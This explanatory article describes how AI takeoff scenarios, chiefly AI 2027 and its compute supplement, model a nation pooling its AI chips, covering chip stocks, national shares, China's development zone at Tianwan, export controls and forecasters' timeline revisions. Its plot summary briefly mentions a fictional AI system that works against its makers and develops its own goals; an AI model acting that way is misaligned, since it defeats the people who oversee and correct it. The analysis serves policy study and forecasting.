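# How AI takeoff scenarios such as AI 2027 model the pooling of a nation's computing power

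## What it means to pool a nation's compute, and why scenarios include it

Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Competing companies own or rent most of it, and each uses its chips for its own models and customers. Some forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that national leaders will pool much of their country's compute, bringing it under one project's direction, once they believe that advanced AI will decide the balance of power. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes China doing this in 2026 and, in one of its two endings, the United States doing so in late 2027. The amount of compute pooled matters in such forecasts because it helps determine how fast a project can improve its AI, and so how far apart the two countries end up.

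### Compute and the national stock

Researchers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations it takes, and a stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its processing performance. *AI 2027* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading American company, has 2.5 million H100e in late 2025. Its new data centres would let it complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 500 times as large as GPT-4's, in 150 days.

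Besides training models, a developer uses compute to run small experiments that test new methods, generate training data for new models with existing ones, run AI assistants for its own researchers and serve paying customers. In the scenario's June 2027, OpenBrain uses 25% of its compute for experiments and 6% to run 250,000 copies of an AI that writes code.

A country's largest AI project can use only part of the country's total compute. That total can mean all the AI compute inside the country's borders or all the AI compute its companies use, wherever the chips are. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the second definition for the United States in 2027 and estimate that its companies together have about 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenBrain has 20%. Rivals hold much of the difference, but even a government that took over every rival could not use the whole 70%. They judge that only 50 of those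 percentage points would be easy to integrate, because the other chips are in small scattered clusters, do critical work elsewhere, or would be too hard to secure to the necessary standard. They give similar reasons for China, where recommendation algorithms for internet services and social networks need part of the compute.

### Pooling and physical concentration

Pooling concerns who directs the chips, and physical concentration means placing them at one site. Either can happen without the other.

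Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips. Company A has 40,000, split evenly among four data centres, and Companies B and C have 30,000 each, all at a single site per company. If A moves all its chips into one new building, the country's largest site grows from 30,000 chips to 40,000, but A's project still has 40% of the national stock. If the government instead orders B and C to run whatever work A assigns them, no chips move and the largest site still holds 30,000, but A's project can use all 100,000. Its pooled share, the fraction of the national stock used for the single project, rises from 40% to 100%.

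Both arrangements appear in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's "cluster" is a network of campuses across the United States, joined by fibre cables with enough capacity that bandwidth isn't a constraint. The only unavoidable drawback is a delay of a few milliseconds. The Chinese companies start by sharing only ideas, since each is busy finishing its current work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI) and divide tasks among their data centres, so that one campus trains a new model, another processes synthetic data and a third runs experiments.

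The main reason to also put the chips in one place is security. Eavesdroppers can tap cables between campuses, whereas the operators of a single guarded site, such as the zone China builds at the Tianwan nuclear plant in AI 2027, can cut its outside connections. However, a single site is also a single point of failure. The pooled share includes any chips the project directs elsewhere, so it can be larger than the share at the site.

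### The arithmetic of a pooled share

One formula covers the quantities that the scenarios use:

**a project's compute = the country's share of world compute × the pooled share**

The result is the project's share of world compute. Invented round numbers show how much the second factor can do.

| Case | Country's share of world compute | Pooled share | Project's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
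| Large country, divided among rivals | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Small country, pooled | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |
| Large country, pooled | 60% | 75% | 45% |

The large country has four times as much compute as the small one. But while the large country's companies compete, its biggest project is only about 1.1 times the size of the small country's single project. If the large country pools three quarters of its compute, the ratio between the projects rises to 3.3, which restores most of the country's fourfold advantage. If both countries pooled the same fraction, the fractions would cancel and the ratio would be exactly four.

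Pooling helps the smaller country catch up only while the larger one's compute stays divided among companies, so when each government decides to pool matters as much as what fraction it pools. Pooling also can't gather more compute than a country already has. If the leading company already has half the nation's compute, pooling the rest can at most double that company's compute, and any further gain has to come from more chips.

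The formula treats all processing power as equally useful, so it overstates the capacity of a project that has to combine many kinds of hardware. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that their pooled Chinese project needs more chips for the same performance, that its chips are worse on average, and that different types are hard to connect efficiently. They assume that a stolen American model then helps Chinese engineers solve most of these problems within about a month. Readers who doubt that assumption have reason to discount the Chinese project's compute.

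### Why a government would pool: takeoff and the progress multiplier

The idea also appears outside fiction. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project under direct government control. It suggests the Defense Production Act (DPA), a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, as a possible legal basis because the act lets the government compel companies to accept certain contracts.

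In the scenarios, the motive for pooling compute is usually takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise very fast. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) measure takeoff from the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming work of the best human engineers faster than they can, and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. If that happened in March 2027, their median forecast is that superintelligence would follow about a year later, meaning AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task. The forecast is very uncertain, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

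That forecast holds training compute fixed and covers progress in software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn compute into capable AI. Developers can apply a better algorithm almost at once, but producing a better chip at scale takes a long time. Over the months of a takeoff, a country cannot add chips nearly as fast as its software improves. Taking over existing chips is therefore one of the few quick ways to expand a project.

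More chips would matter because compute becomes the scarce input once AI labour is plentiful. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster. They expect overall algorithmic progress to become only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain has 300,000 AI researchers thinking at about 50 times human speed, but a shortage of compute for experiments limits their progress.

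AI 2027 expresses these speed-ups as an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a project improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a project makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading project, one that uses AI to speed up its research and one that is not allowed to. Neither version may significantly increase its compute.

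The multiplier therefore compares a project's speed with AI help to its own speed without it, not to a rival's speed. For example, project X might make one unit of algorithmic progress a month without AI help, while project Y, with fewer chips for experiments, makes half a unit. If both have a multiplier of 10, X makes ten units a month and Y makes five, so Y would need a multiplier of 20 to keep pace. Pooling can also change a project's speed without changing its multiplier, because extra chips would help the project with or without AI assistance.

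The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to growing compute. With a multiplier of 10, total progress therefore runs at roughly (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times its normal rate, which *AI 2027* rounds to about five.

### *AI 2027* as a scenario forecast

A scenario forecast describes one concrete path into the future, so including an event does not mean that it is likely. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contains. On high-level matters, including government involvement, they tried to write what they thought most likely, but they considered many of the specifics unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story's AIs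 develop.

The scenario includes some events that were not the likeliest for their month, because choosing only the likeliest would have made the story too calm. Lifland's example was a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. It is never the best guess for a single month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. A government's seizure of private data centres could be an event of this kind. Its inclusion reflects a judgment that something like it may well happen, much more than a view about the exact month or percentage.

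Five people wrote *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, who made the compute forecast; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded the result and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies in a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Lifland said in his AXRP interview that the team did most of the compute forecast early and used its numbers in the story, and that small changes to those numbers would generally make little difference to it. The team regards its account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than what follows. For 2027, they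 thought it plausible that progress could be up to about five times slower or faster.

In the story, China's leaders are short of chips in mid-2026, and the country's best AI company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. They begin to nationalise AI research and gather the other companies around DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. OpenBrain's AIs fully automate coding by March and take over most of its research by the summer. In August the White House drafts a plan to hand trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain. In October, after signs that the newest system is working against its makers, a committee of officials and executives decides whether to keep using it. In the race ending, they keep using it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain retires the system and its lead shrinks, and in November the President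 merges the leading American projects to protect that lead.

### How the authors' timelines have moved

The year in AI 2027's title was the one its authors considered the single most likely for AGI. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander advised readers to treat the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast.

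For most of the following year, AI progress seemed slower than the scenario predicted. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

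The forecast dates then moved earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the team's timelines slightly further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger change on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, an AI good enough for a company to do without its human researchers, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

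Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself, which is five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The new dates are tentative because they rely heavily on one report, and METR's own plausible range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also shortened his timelines, but not as far as Lifland and colleagues did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

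## The compute forecast behind AI 2027: who holds the world's AI chips

The shares of world compute in *AI 2027* come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement published with the scenario. Dean projects how many AI chips the world will have by the end of 2027, then divides them among the companies and countries likely to use them. Dean regards both steps as informed forecasts that depend little on the story, but the second includes the number that represents Chinese pooling, the share of China's compute that goes to advanced AI.

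### The world's stock of AI chips

Dean counts only chips that are at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. The A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021, narrowly qualifies. By this definition, the world had the equivalent of about 10 million H100s in March 2025. Dean expects that stock to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million by December 2027.

That rate is roughly the product of two trends. Each year, chips of a given size become about 1.35 times as powerful, and manufacturers produce about 1.65 times as much chip area. To estimate the second trend, Dean looked for the slowest step in manufacturing. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of these chips, has enough capacity to produce the silicon until at least 2028. The tighter limits are advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Dean expects capacity for each to double every year, but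 divides that growth factor by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.

The year-end totals are 8.5 million H100e in 2024, 18 million in 2025, 40 million in 2026 and 100 million in 2027. Manufacturers would make 60 million H100e in 2027, so the shares at the end of that year depend more on who receives the new chips than on who held the existing ones in January.

### Why owners and users differ

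Many leading AI developers rent their compute. OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic rents them from Amazon. A list of chip owners would therefore show OpenAI with almost no compute in 2024, although it was using about 460,000 H100e by the end of that year. It would also overstate Google's AI effort. Google owned 21% of the world's compute, but Dean estimates that only 30% of Google's chips were used for AGI development, while most of the rest ran recommendation systems and similar services.

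Dean therefore starts with owners and then reassigns their chips to users. For 2025, Dean estimates ownership from each company's announced spending. For example, Dean assumes that 70% of the $80 billion Microsoft had announced would buy AI servers at about $23,000 per H100e, which gives 2.4 million H100e. Dean then reassigns the chips using reported rental deals and rough guesses about how companies divide their chips between advanced AI and other work.

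| User | Share of world compute, end of 2024 | Projected share, December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as the leading company | 5% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Google, AGI development only | 6% | 16% |
| Meta, AGI development only | 4% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China, AGI development only | 2–3% | 12% |
| Other US users | 23% | 11% |
| Users in the rest of the world | 18% | 11% |

The table omits the other work of Google, Meta and the Chinese companies. Dean puts OpenAI first only as an illustration, and OpenBrain holds that position in the scenario.

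In the forecast, the leading company's compute grows about 40-fold over the three years, because the world's stock grows roughly tenfold and the company's share of it roughly quadruples. This requires no government intervention. Dean expects the company's annual revenue to rise from $4 billion to $140 billion, which pays for the chips, while smaller users' share of the world's compute shrinks. Research experiments would take 35% of the company's compute by late 2027, up from 4% in 2024, and paying customers' use would fall from 33% to 13%.

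### How China reaches 12%

Dean estimates that China's share of the world's compute in 2024 was 14%. The large Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu owned about 9%. Owners outside the United States and China had another 9%. Dean assigns half of that to Chinese users, because many of the chips are in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably rent them or smuggle them home. The sum is 13.5%, which Dean rounds up. Dean counts chips by who uses them, so China's share includes chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

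For 2027, Dean keeps the total at about 13% but raises the part devoted to AGI development to 90%, which gives 11.7%, rounded to 12% in the table. Dean thus models pooling as a change in how China uses its chips.

China's total compute would grow 11-fold, from about 1.2 million H100e to 13 million, almost entirely because the world's stock grows. If China used 20% of its compute for advanced AI in 2024, raising that share to 90% multiplies the amount by another 4.5. Together the two changes increase Chinese compute for advanced AI about 49-fold, slightly more than the leading American company's increase.

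A shift to 90% need not involve the state. Dean projects the same fraction for Google, up from 30%, and 80% for Meta, and attributes neither to a government order. Nationalisation would add unified control of all the Chinese chips. Dean expects China to unify its compute, but the figures don't reflect this, because the Chinese row combines all the country's developers in both years. The five American developers have separate rows, and combined they would have 65% of world compute in 2027, compared with China's 12%.

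### Figures that do not agree

Dean gives two values for the fraction of Chinese compute that went to AGI development in 2024. The estimate for that year uses 20%, which yields about 3% of world compute, but the projection for 2027 lists the 2024 figures as 40% and 2%. Those figures are incompatible, because China had 14% of world compute and 40% of that is 5.6%. The intended value is probably 20%. If it were 40%, redirection would multiply China's compute for advanced AI by only 2.25.

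Dean's forecast gives China 13% of world compute in 2027, but the method used for 2024 would give it 10.5%. That is the 8% he expects the four large Chinese companies to own, plus half of the 5% he expects owners in the rest of the world to have. Smuggled chips might explain some of the difference, because Dean expects other Chinese organisations to obtain significant quantities, but the forecast doesn't list these chips separately.

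*AI 2027* itself gives China 12% in mid-2026 and 10% in August 2027. The first figure matches the total of roughly 12% in the supplement's summary, and the second is close to the 10.5% that the ownership shares imply.

These differences matter less than the assumption about redirection, as a recalculation of the Chinese project's share in December 2027 shows.

| Basis | China's total share | Part used for advanced AI | Chinese project's share |
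|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's stated figures | 13% | 90% | 11.7% |
| Dean's 2024 method with the 2027 ownership shares | 10.5% | 90% | 9.5% |
| The same, without any foreign-owned chips | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |
| Stated total, with no redirection after 2024 | 13% | 20% or 40% | 2.6% or 5.2% |

The American figures contain a smaller error. Dean forecasts that xAI will own 9% of world compute in 2027 and use exactly what it owns, but lists its use as 12%. Changing that to 9% brings the total for all users to about 100%. American users then have about 77%, somewhat more than the 70% in the story.

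### What the leading developers had by the end of 2025

The forecast of the world's stock has held up well so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its inputs, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Dean forecast 18 million. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, which implies it began the year smaller than Dean thought and grew faster.

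Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives estimates for individual developers. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to 1.74 million H100e using the power needs of the Nvidia models on sale at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is less certain because the main evidence is an OpenAI memo to investors about Anthropic's capacity.

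| Developer | Estimated compute, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | no interval given | 4% |

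The last column shows each central estimate as a share of the stock that was probably running. Dean projected that the leading company would have 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million, in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's figure is close to that projection and well below the 2.5 million that OpenBrain has in the story.

A 20% share for one company by December 2027 also looks attainable. Epoch AI put OpenAI at 10–15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025 and described a simple case in which the top developers' compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. If OpenAI grew at that pace for two years, its share would reach 18–27%. The trend could end sooner, because spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers had absorbed most of the available compute, their compute could keep growing at the same pace only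 if investment more than doubled every year.

The evidence is weaker that large technology companies will devote nearly all their chips to advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about 46% of Google's running chips at the end of 2025, and that Meta's AI laboratory used about 52% of Meta's. Both estimates involve much guesswork, and range from roughly a third to two thirds for DeepMind and a third to four fifths for Meta's laboratory. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served cloud customers, some of whom use DeepMind's models. To reach Dean's 90%, Google would have to displace many of the cloud customers who don't use those models, and much of its own advertising and search work, within two years.

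Chinese technology companies run similar businesses. A government could order them to stop, which is one reason to think 90% is more plausible in a nationalised system than in a commercial one. But stopping would be expensive, and Epoch AI has no comparable estimate of how Chinese companies divide their chips.

### National shares, and why the unit matters

American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, uses Epoch's data to estimate that the main American cloud providers own about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold, or 80%. These figures count chips by owner, regardless of where the chips are or who rents them.

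China's share of the world's AI chips depends heavily on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a later scenario about Europe, puts it at about 5% by processing performance (in H100e) but 11.5% by the electrical power the chips need (in gigawatts). Both figures draw on the ownership data that Epoch AI published with *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The share is larger in gigawatts because Chinese chips do less work per unit of power. The two percentages imply that China's chips need about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's.

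Europe 2031 uses gigawatts because they suit questions about electricity supply, and because American and European data centres rely on the same hardware, so the choice of unit hardly affects a comparison between those two. H100e is much closer to what matters in a race between an American and a Chinese project, since a project gains nothing from chips that merely consume more power. The 11.5% does not confirm the forecast, despite being close to Dean's 12%, because the ownership figure is less than half as large in Dean's unit.

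Epoch AI bases the H100e conversion on a chip's maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic, but a chip's usefulness varies with the task. Running a finished model often depends more on how quickly the chip can read from memory. Dean therefore switches to a memory-based unit when estimating how many AI researchers OpenBrain can run. One of the chips imagined for 2027 equals 100 H100s in processing but 200 in memory speed. A country's share of the world's computing power, measured in H100e, can therefore be accurate for training but misstate its capacity to run large numbers of AI workers.

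In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that 12% "still seems like a reasonable estimate" of China's share, although they had too little data to grade the scenario's prediction for the largest Chinese company. That estimate can fit with 5% ownership if Chinese companies also use rented chips or chips that the ownership data miss. Out of 20 million H100e, 12% is 2.4 million and 5% is 1 million, so these chips would have to supply the other 1.4 million.

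China's own factories are unlikely to close that gap soon. Huawei's best AI chip has about half the performance of an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, which is similar to what Dean assumed for Chinese chips in general.

### Chips in overseas data centres

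Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese firms rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. Combined with the 1 million H100e that Chinese companies own, this would give China about 8% of the world's compute at the lower bound and 50% at the upper bound. To reach a 12% share, Chinese firms would need to rent 1.4 million H100e, which is near the bottom of the range.

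Dean tries to fill this gap by assuming that Chinese users have half of the compute owned in the rest of the world. If the total stock is 20 million H100e and the rest of the world's share is still 9%, they would have 900,000. The assumption could be too low, because it leaves out any chips that Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, or too high from now on, because the United States has begun to restrict this kind of access.

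The US already required licences for advanced chips destined for companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent, even outside China. Chinese companies could get around this by renting chips. Legitimate data-centre operators could also keep using chips they already had under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained in June.

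In mid-November 2026 the agency issued a rule on remote access, which it said was meant to stop users from avoiding existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect immediately, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must identify their end users. Sellers also need new licences to supply advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to obtain the licences.

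Dean cites Malaysia and Singapore to justify assigning half of the rest of the world's compute to China. If the rule ended all Chinese use of those chips, China's share in December 2027 would fall from 10.5% to 8% on Dean's ownership figures, and a project with 90% of China's compute would have 7.2% of the world's. This is the largest loss possible under Dean's method. The loss would be smaller if smuggling continued, the government granted licences, or chips already installed stayed in use. But since 60% of the compute in Dean's 2027 stock would be new that year, even a rule that affected only new sales could have a large effect by December.

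Rented chips would also be the hardest for the Chinese government to pool. It can order Alibaba or Tencent to hand over chips in China, but it has no such power over a foreign company that owns a data centre in Malaysia. That company could end the contract, or the US government could press it to do so, just as China began to pool its compute. China also couldn't easily move the chips to a secure site at home. The forecast's 12% therefore includes some compute that China might lose in a crisis.

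### Later estimates from the AI Futures Project

Europe 2031 reports a newer compute forecast by the AI Futures Project that had not yet been published. In that forecast, growth in world compute slows from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the finest circuits on chips are scarce. Europe 2031 therefore expects about 370 GW of AI data centres worldwide in 2031, compared with the AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate of 435 GW by 2030.

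The same forthcoming work projects that China's share will rise to around 15% by 2031. Europe 2031 measures this share in gigawatts. In H100e, it would be only about 7% if Chinese hardware stayed as inefficient relative to other hardware as it is now. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* said the projections would accompany a scenario called AI 2030. The AI Futures Project's next major scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and recommends a course of action instead of predicting one.

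In August 2026, Lifland and two colleagues noted that the input data for the project's timelines model dated from the previous December. Halstead, one of the two, had since come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure. Higher spending would speed up compute growth in the near term, even if a shortage of chipmaking machines slows it later in the decade.

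## The Chinese case in AI 2027: a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant

Dean's forecast models Chinese pooling as a single number, with 90% of the country's AI compute going to advanced AI by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* describes how China reaches that share. The process begins in mid-2026, more than a year before the American companies merge, so its first steps can already be compared with real events.

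### What sets off the pooling

No single event leads China to pool its compute. In the scenario, DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's in mid-2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this with early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model competitive with one that OpenAI had released a month earlier. They think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had a model about as good as R1 for a few months before releasing its own.

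DeepCent does impressive work, but a shortage of chips limits it, and the government has given it little support. The General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party prefers manufacturing to software and distrusts software companies. Party hawks warn that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he commits to the large AI effort he has been avoiding.

The lag and the shortage explain why pooling would appeal to China, but neither is new in mid-2026, so the timing depends on the General Secretary changing his mind.

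Some party members also discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, which in the scenario still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. Unlike pooling, either action would cut the supply of chips to the United States.

### From shared ideas to a single project

The General Secretary creates a mechanism for AI companies to share information. Over the next year it grows into a collective led by DeepCent, where all the best researchers pool their algorithms, datasets and compute. The government also creates the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear plant, with a huge data centre for DeepCent and guarded offices and homes to which the researchers will eventually move.

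*AI 2027* puts almost 50% of China's AI compute in the collective from the start, but the companies share only ideas at first. They begin pooling compute late in the year, when they divide tasks among their data centres and about half of the national stock starts to serve a common project.

The story gives the zone's size at two later dates, and its other figures allow rough estimates of the rest. Asterisks in the table mark figures calculated from numbers in the story or in Dean's forecast.

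| Date in the story | National stock | Share working for DeepCent's project | Share in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 million H100e | Almost 50%, but sharing only ideas | Power supply ready, chips still to come |
| February 2027 | 5 million* | About 70%* | 40% (2 million H100e) |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million* | 75%, or "almost all" | 60% (5 million H100e) |
| December 2027 | 13 million | About 77%* | About 77%* |

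The 70% figure for February is the least certain. OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute that month, and Dean expects the leading company to average 7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027, so DeepCent would have 3.5 million of China's 5 million.

The story's main text and its footnote give different figures for DeepCent's share of China's compute in August. DeepCent has almost all of it according to the main text, but the footnote puts 60% in the zone and another 15% elsewhere for less sensitive work, a total of 75%. China has 10% of the world's compute at this point, so DeepCent has either nearly 10% or about 7.5% of the world total.

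The December figures come from the slowdown ending, in which DeepCent works entirely inside the zone. OpenBrain then has 50% of the world's compute, five times as much as DeepCent, so DeepCent has about 10%. That is 77% of the 13% that Dean assigns to China.

### Why the shares are not higher

Kokotajlo and colleagues start the collective with only half of China's compute because many of the other chips are needed for services such as recommendation algorithms, and some are in small, scattered clusters.

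AI 2027 gives a different reason why the zone gets only a little over 80% of new chips at first. Companies have already placed large orders for other purposes and don't want to give all their compute to the national effort. That they can hold some back implies that nationalisation is still incomplete in mid-2026. The zone's share of new chips passes 90% by the end of the year, according to one footnote, and approaches 100% by August 2027. Another footnote still puts it at 80% in late 2026.

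By August, China has pooled all its chips except those at sites it hasn't hardened against American cyberattacks. The zone has no outside connections, and its operators have separated its internal systems from one another.

These are sensible reasons for a limit, but they don't show why it should be 50% rather than 30% or 70%. Still, 50% is a modest starting figure, since Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Meta suggest that a large technology company may already use about half of its chips for its main AI laboratory. A Chinese collective could therefore begin near 50% without closing many other services. Moving to 75% or 90% would be much more disruptive.

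### How new chips could fill the zone

In AI 2027, China mostly sends new chips to the zone instead of dismantling existing data centres and moving their hardware. This can put most of the country's chips at one site if the national stock grows quickly, because the old chips soon become a small part of the total.

A simple calculation shows whether new chips alone could produce the story's shares. It is a reconstruction and does not appear in *AI 2027*. If no old chips move, then:

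**zone's share of the stock = share of new chips sent to the zone × (1 − starting stock ÷ current stock)**

The reconstruction starts from the story's figure of 3 million H100e in mid-2026. It uses 7 million for August 2027, which is 10% of a world stock of about 70 million, and 10–12 million for December, which is 10–12% of Dean's world stock of 100 million. The zone receives 80–90% of the new chips. The last two columns repeat the calculation with half as many new chips.

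| Date | National stock | Zone's share | Stock with half the additions | Zone's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 5 million | 32–36% | 4 million | 20–23% |
| August 2027 | 7 million | 46–51% | 5 million | 32–36% |
| December 2027, low | 10 million | 56–63% | 6.5 million | 43–48% |
| December 2027, high | 12 million | 60–68% | 7.5 million | 48–54% |

At the faster growth rate, new chips alone bring the zone to about half of the national stock by August and roughly 60% or more by December. Dean's figure of 13 million for December puts the upper end at 69%. China would have to divert deliveries for a year and a half, but it wouldn't have to empty any existing data centres.

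The shares in the story are somewhat higher. In August, the zone has 5 million H100e out of an implied 8.3 million. China has added 5.3 million since mid-2026, so the zone must have received about 94% of the new capacity. That is possible if its share of new chips rose from 80% to nearly 100% over that period.

The 40% figure for February is harder to account for. China has added 2 million H100e since mid-2026, and 80% of that is 1.6 million, but the zone has 2 million. AI 2027 seems to count from an earlier date. According to a footnote, China's compute has doubled since early 2026, which means it grew from 2.5 million to 5 million H100e, and 80% of that increase is 2 million. But the zone didn't exist in early 2026. Either China moved about 400,000 H100e of older chips into it, or the figure is slightly too high.

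If the stock grew half as fast, the zone would need 3 million H100e to reach 60% of a 5-million stock by August, but new deliveries would supply at most 1.8 million. China would have to move the other 1.2 million, or 40% of its mid-2026 stock, from existing sites. Those chips would do no work during the move, and the services that had used them would need replacement chips.

### Whether China's stock is growing fast enough

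In the story, China's stock doubles from 1.5 million H100e in mid-2025 to 3 million in mid-2026. Huawei supplies 800,000 of the added H100e, smuggled chips account for 450,000 and legal imports for 250,000, so nearly half of the growth depends on foreign hardware.

Official Chinese figures show a smaller stock but faster growth. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts China's capacity at 788 EFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic in June 2025. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (Xinhua, 2026) reports 2,185 EFLOPS a year later, an increase of 177%. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an EFLOPS, so the totals correspond to roughly 0.8 million and 2.2 million H100e.

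The conversion is rough. The official total may include chips too inefficient for Dean's definition, and it describes capacity in China, so it would leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, the stock has grown quickly. Tao reports that the market research firm IDC had expected 2,782 EFLOPS by 2028, and China had almost four fifths of that by mid-2026. If the stock kept growing at the official rate, a zone that began taking 80–90% of new chips in June 2026 would hold 56–63% of the total by August 2027.

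Chip production makes that growth hard to sustain. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. In AI 2027, Huawei makes 2 million 910C chips in the year to mid-2026. The periods overlap only partly, but Huawei would have needed to increase production enormously in early 2026 to reach that figure. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the processors, was using more than 93% of the capacity of its most advanced stable production process, and high-bandwidth memory was also scarce.

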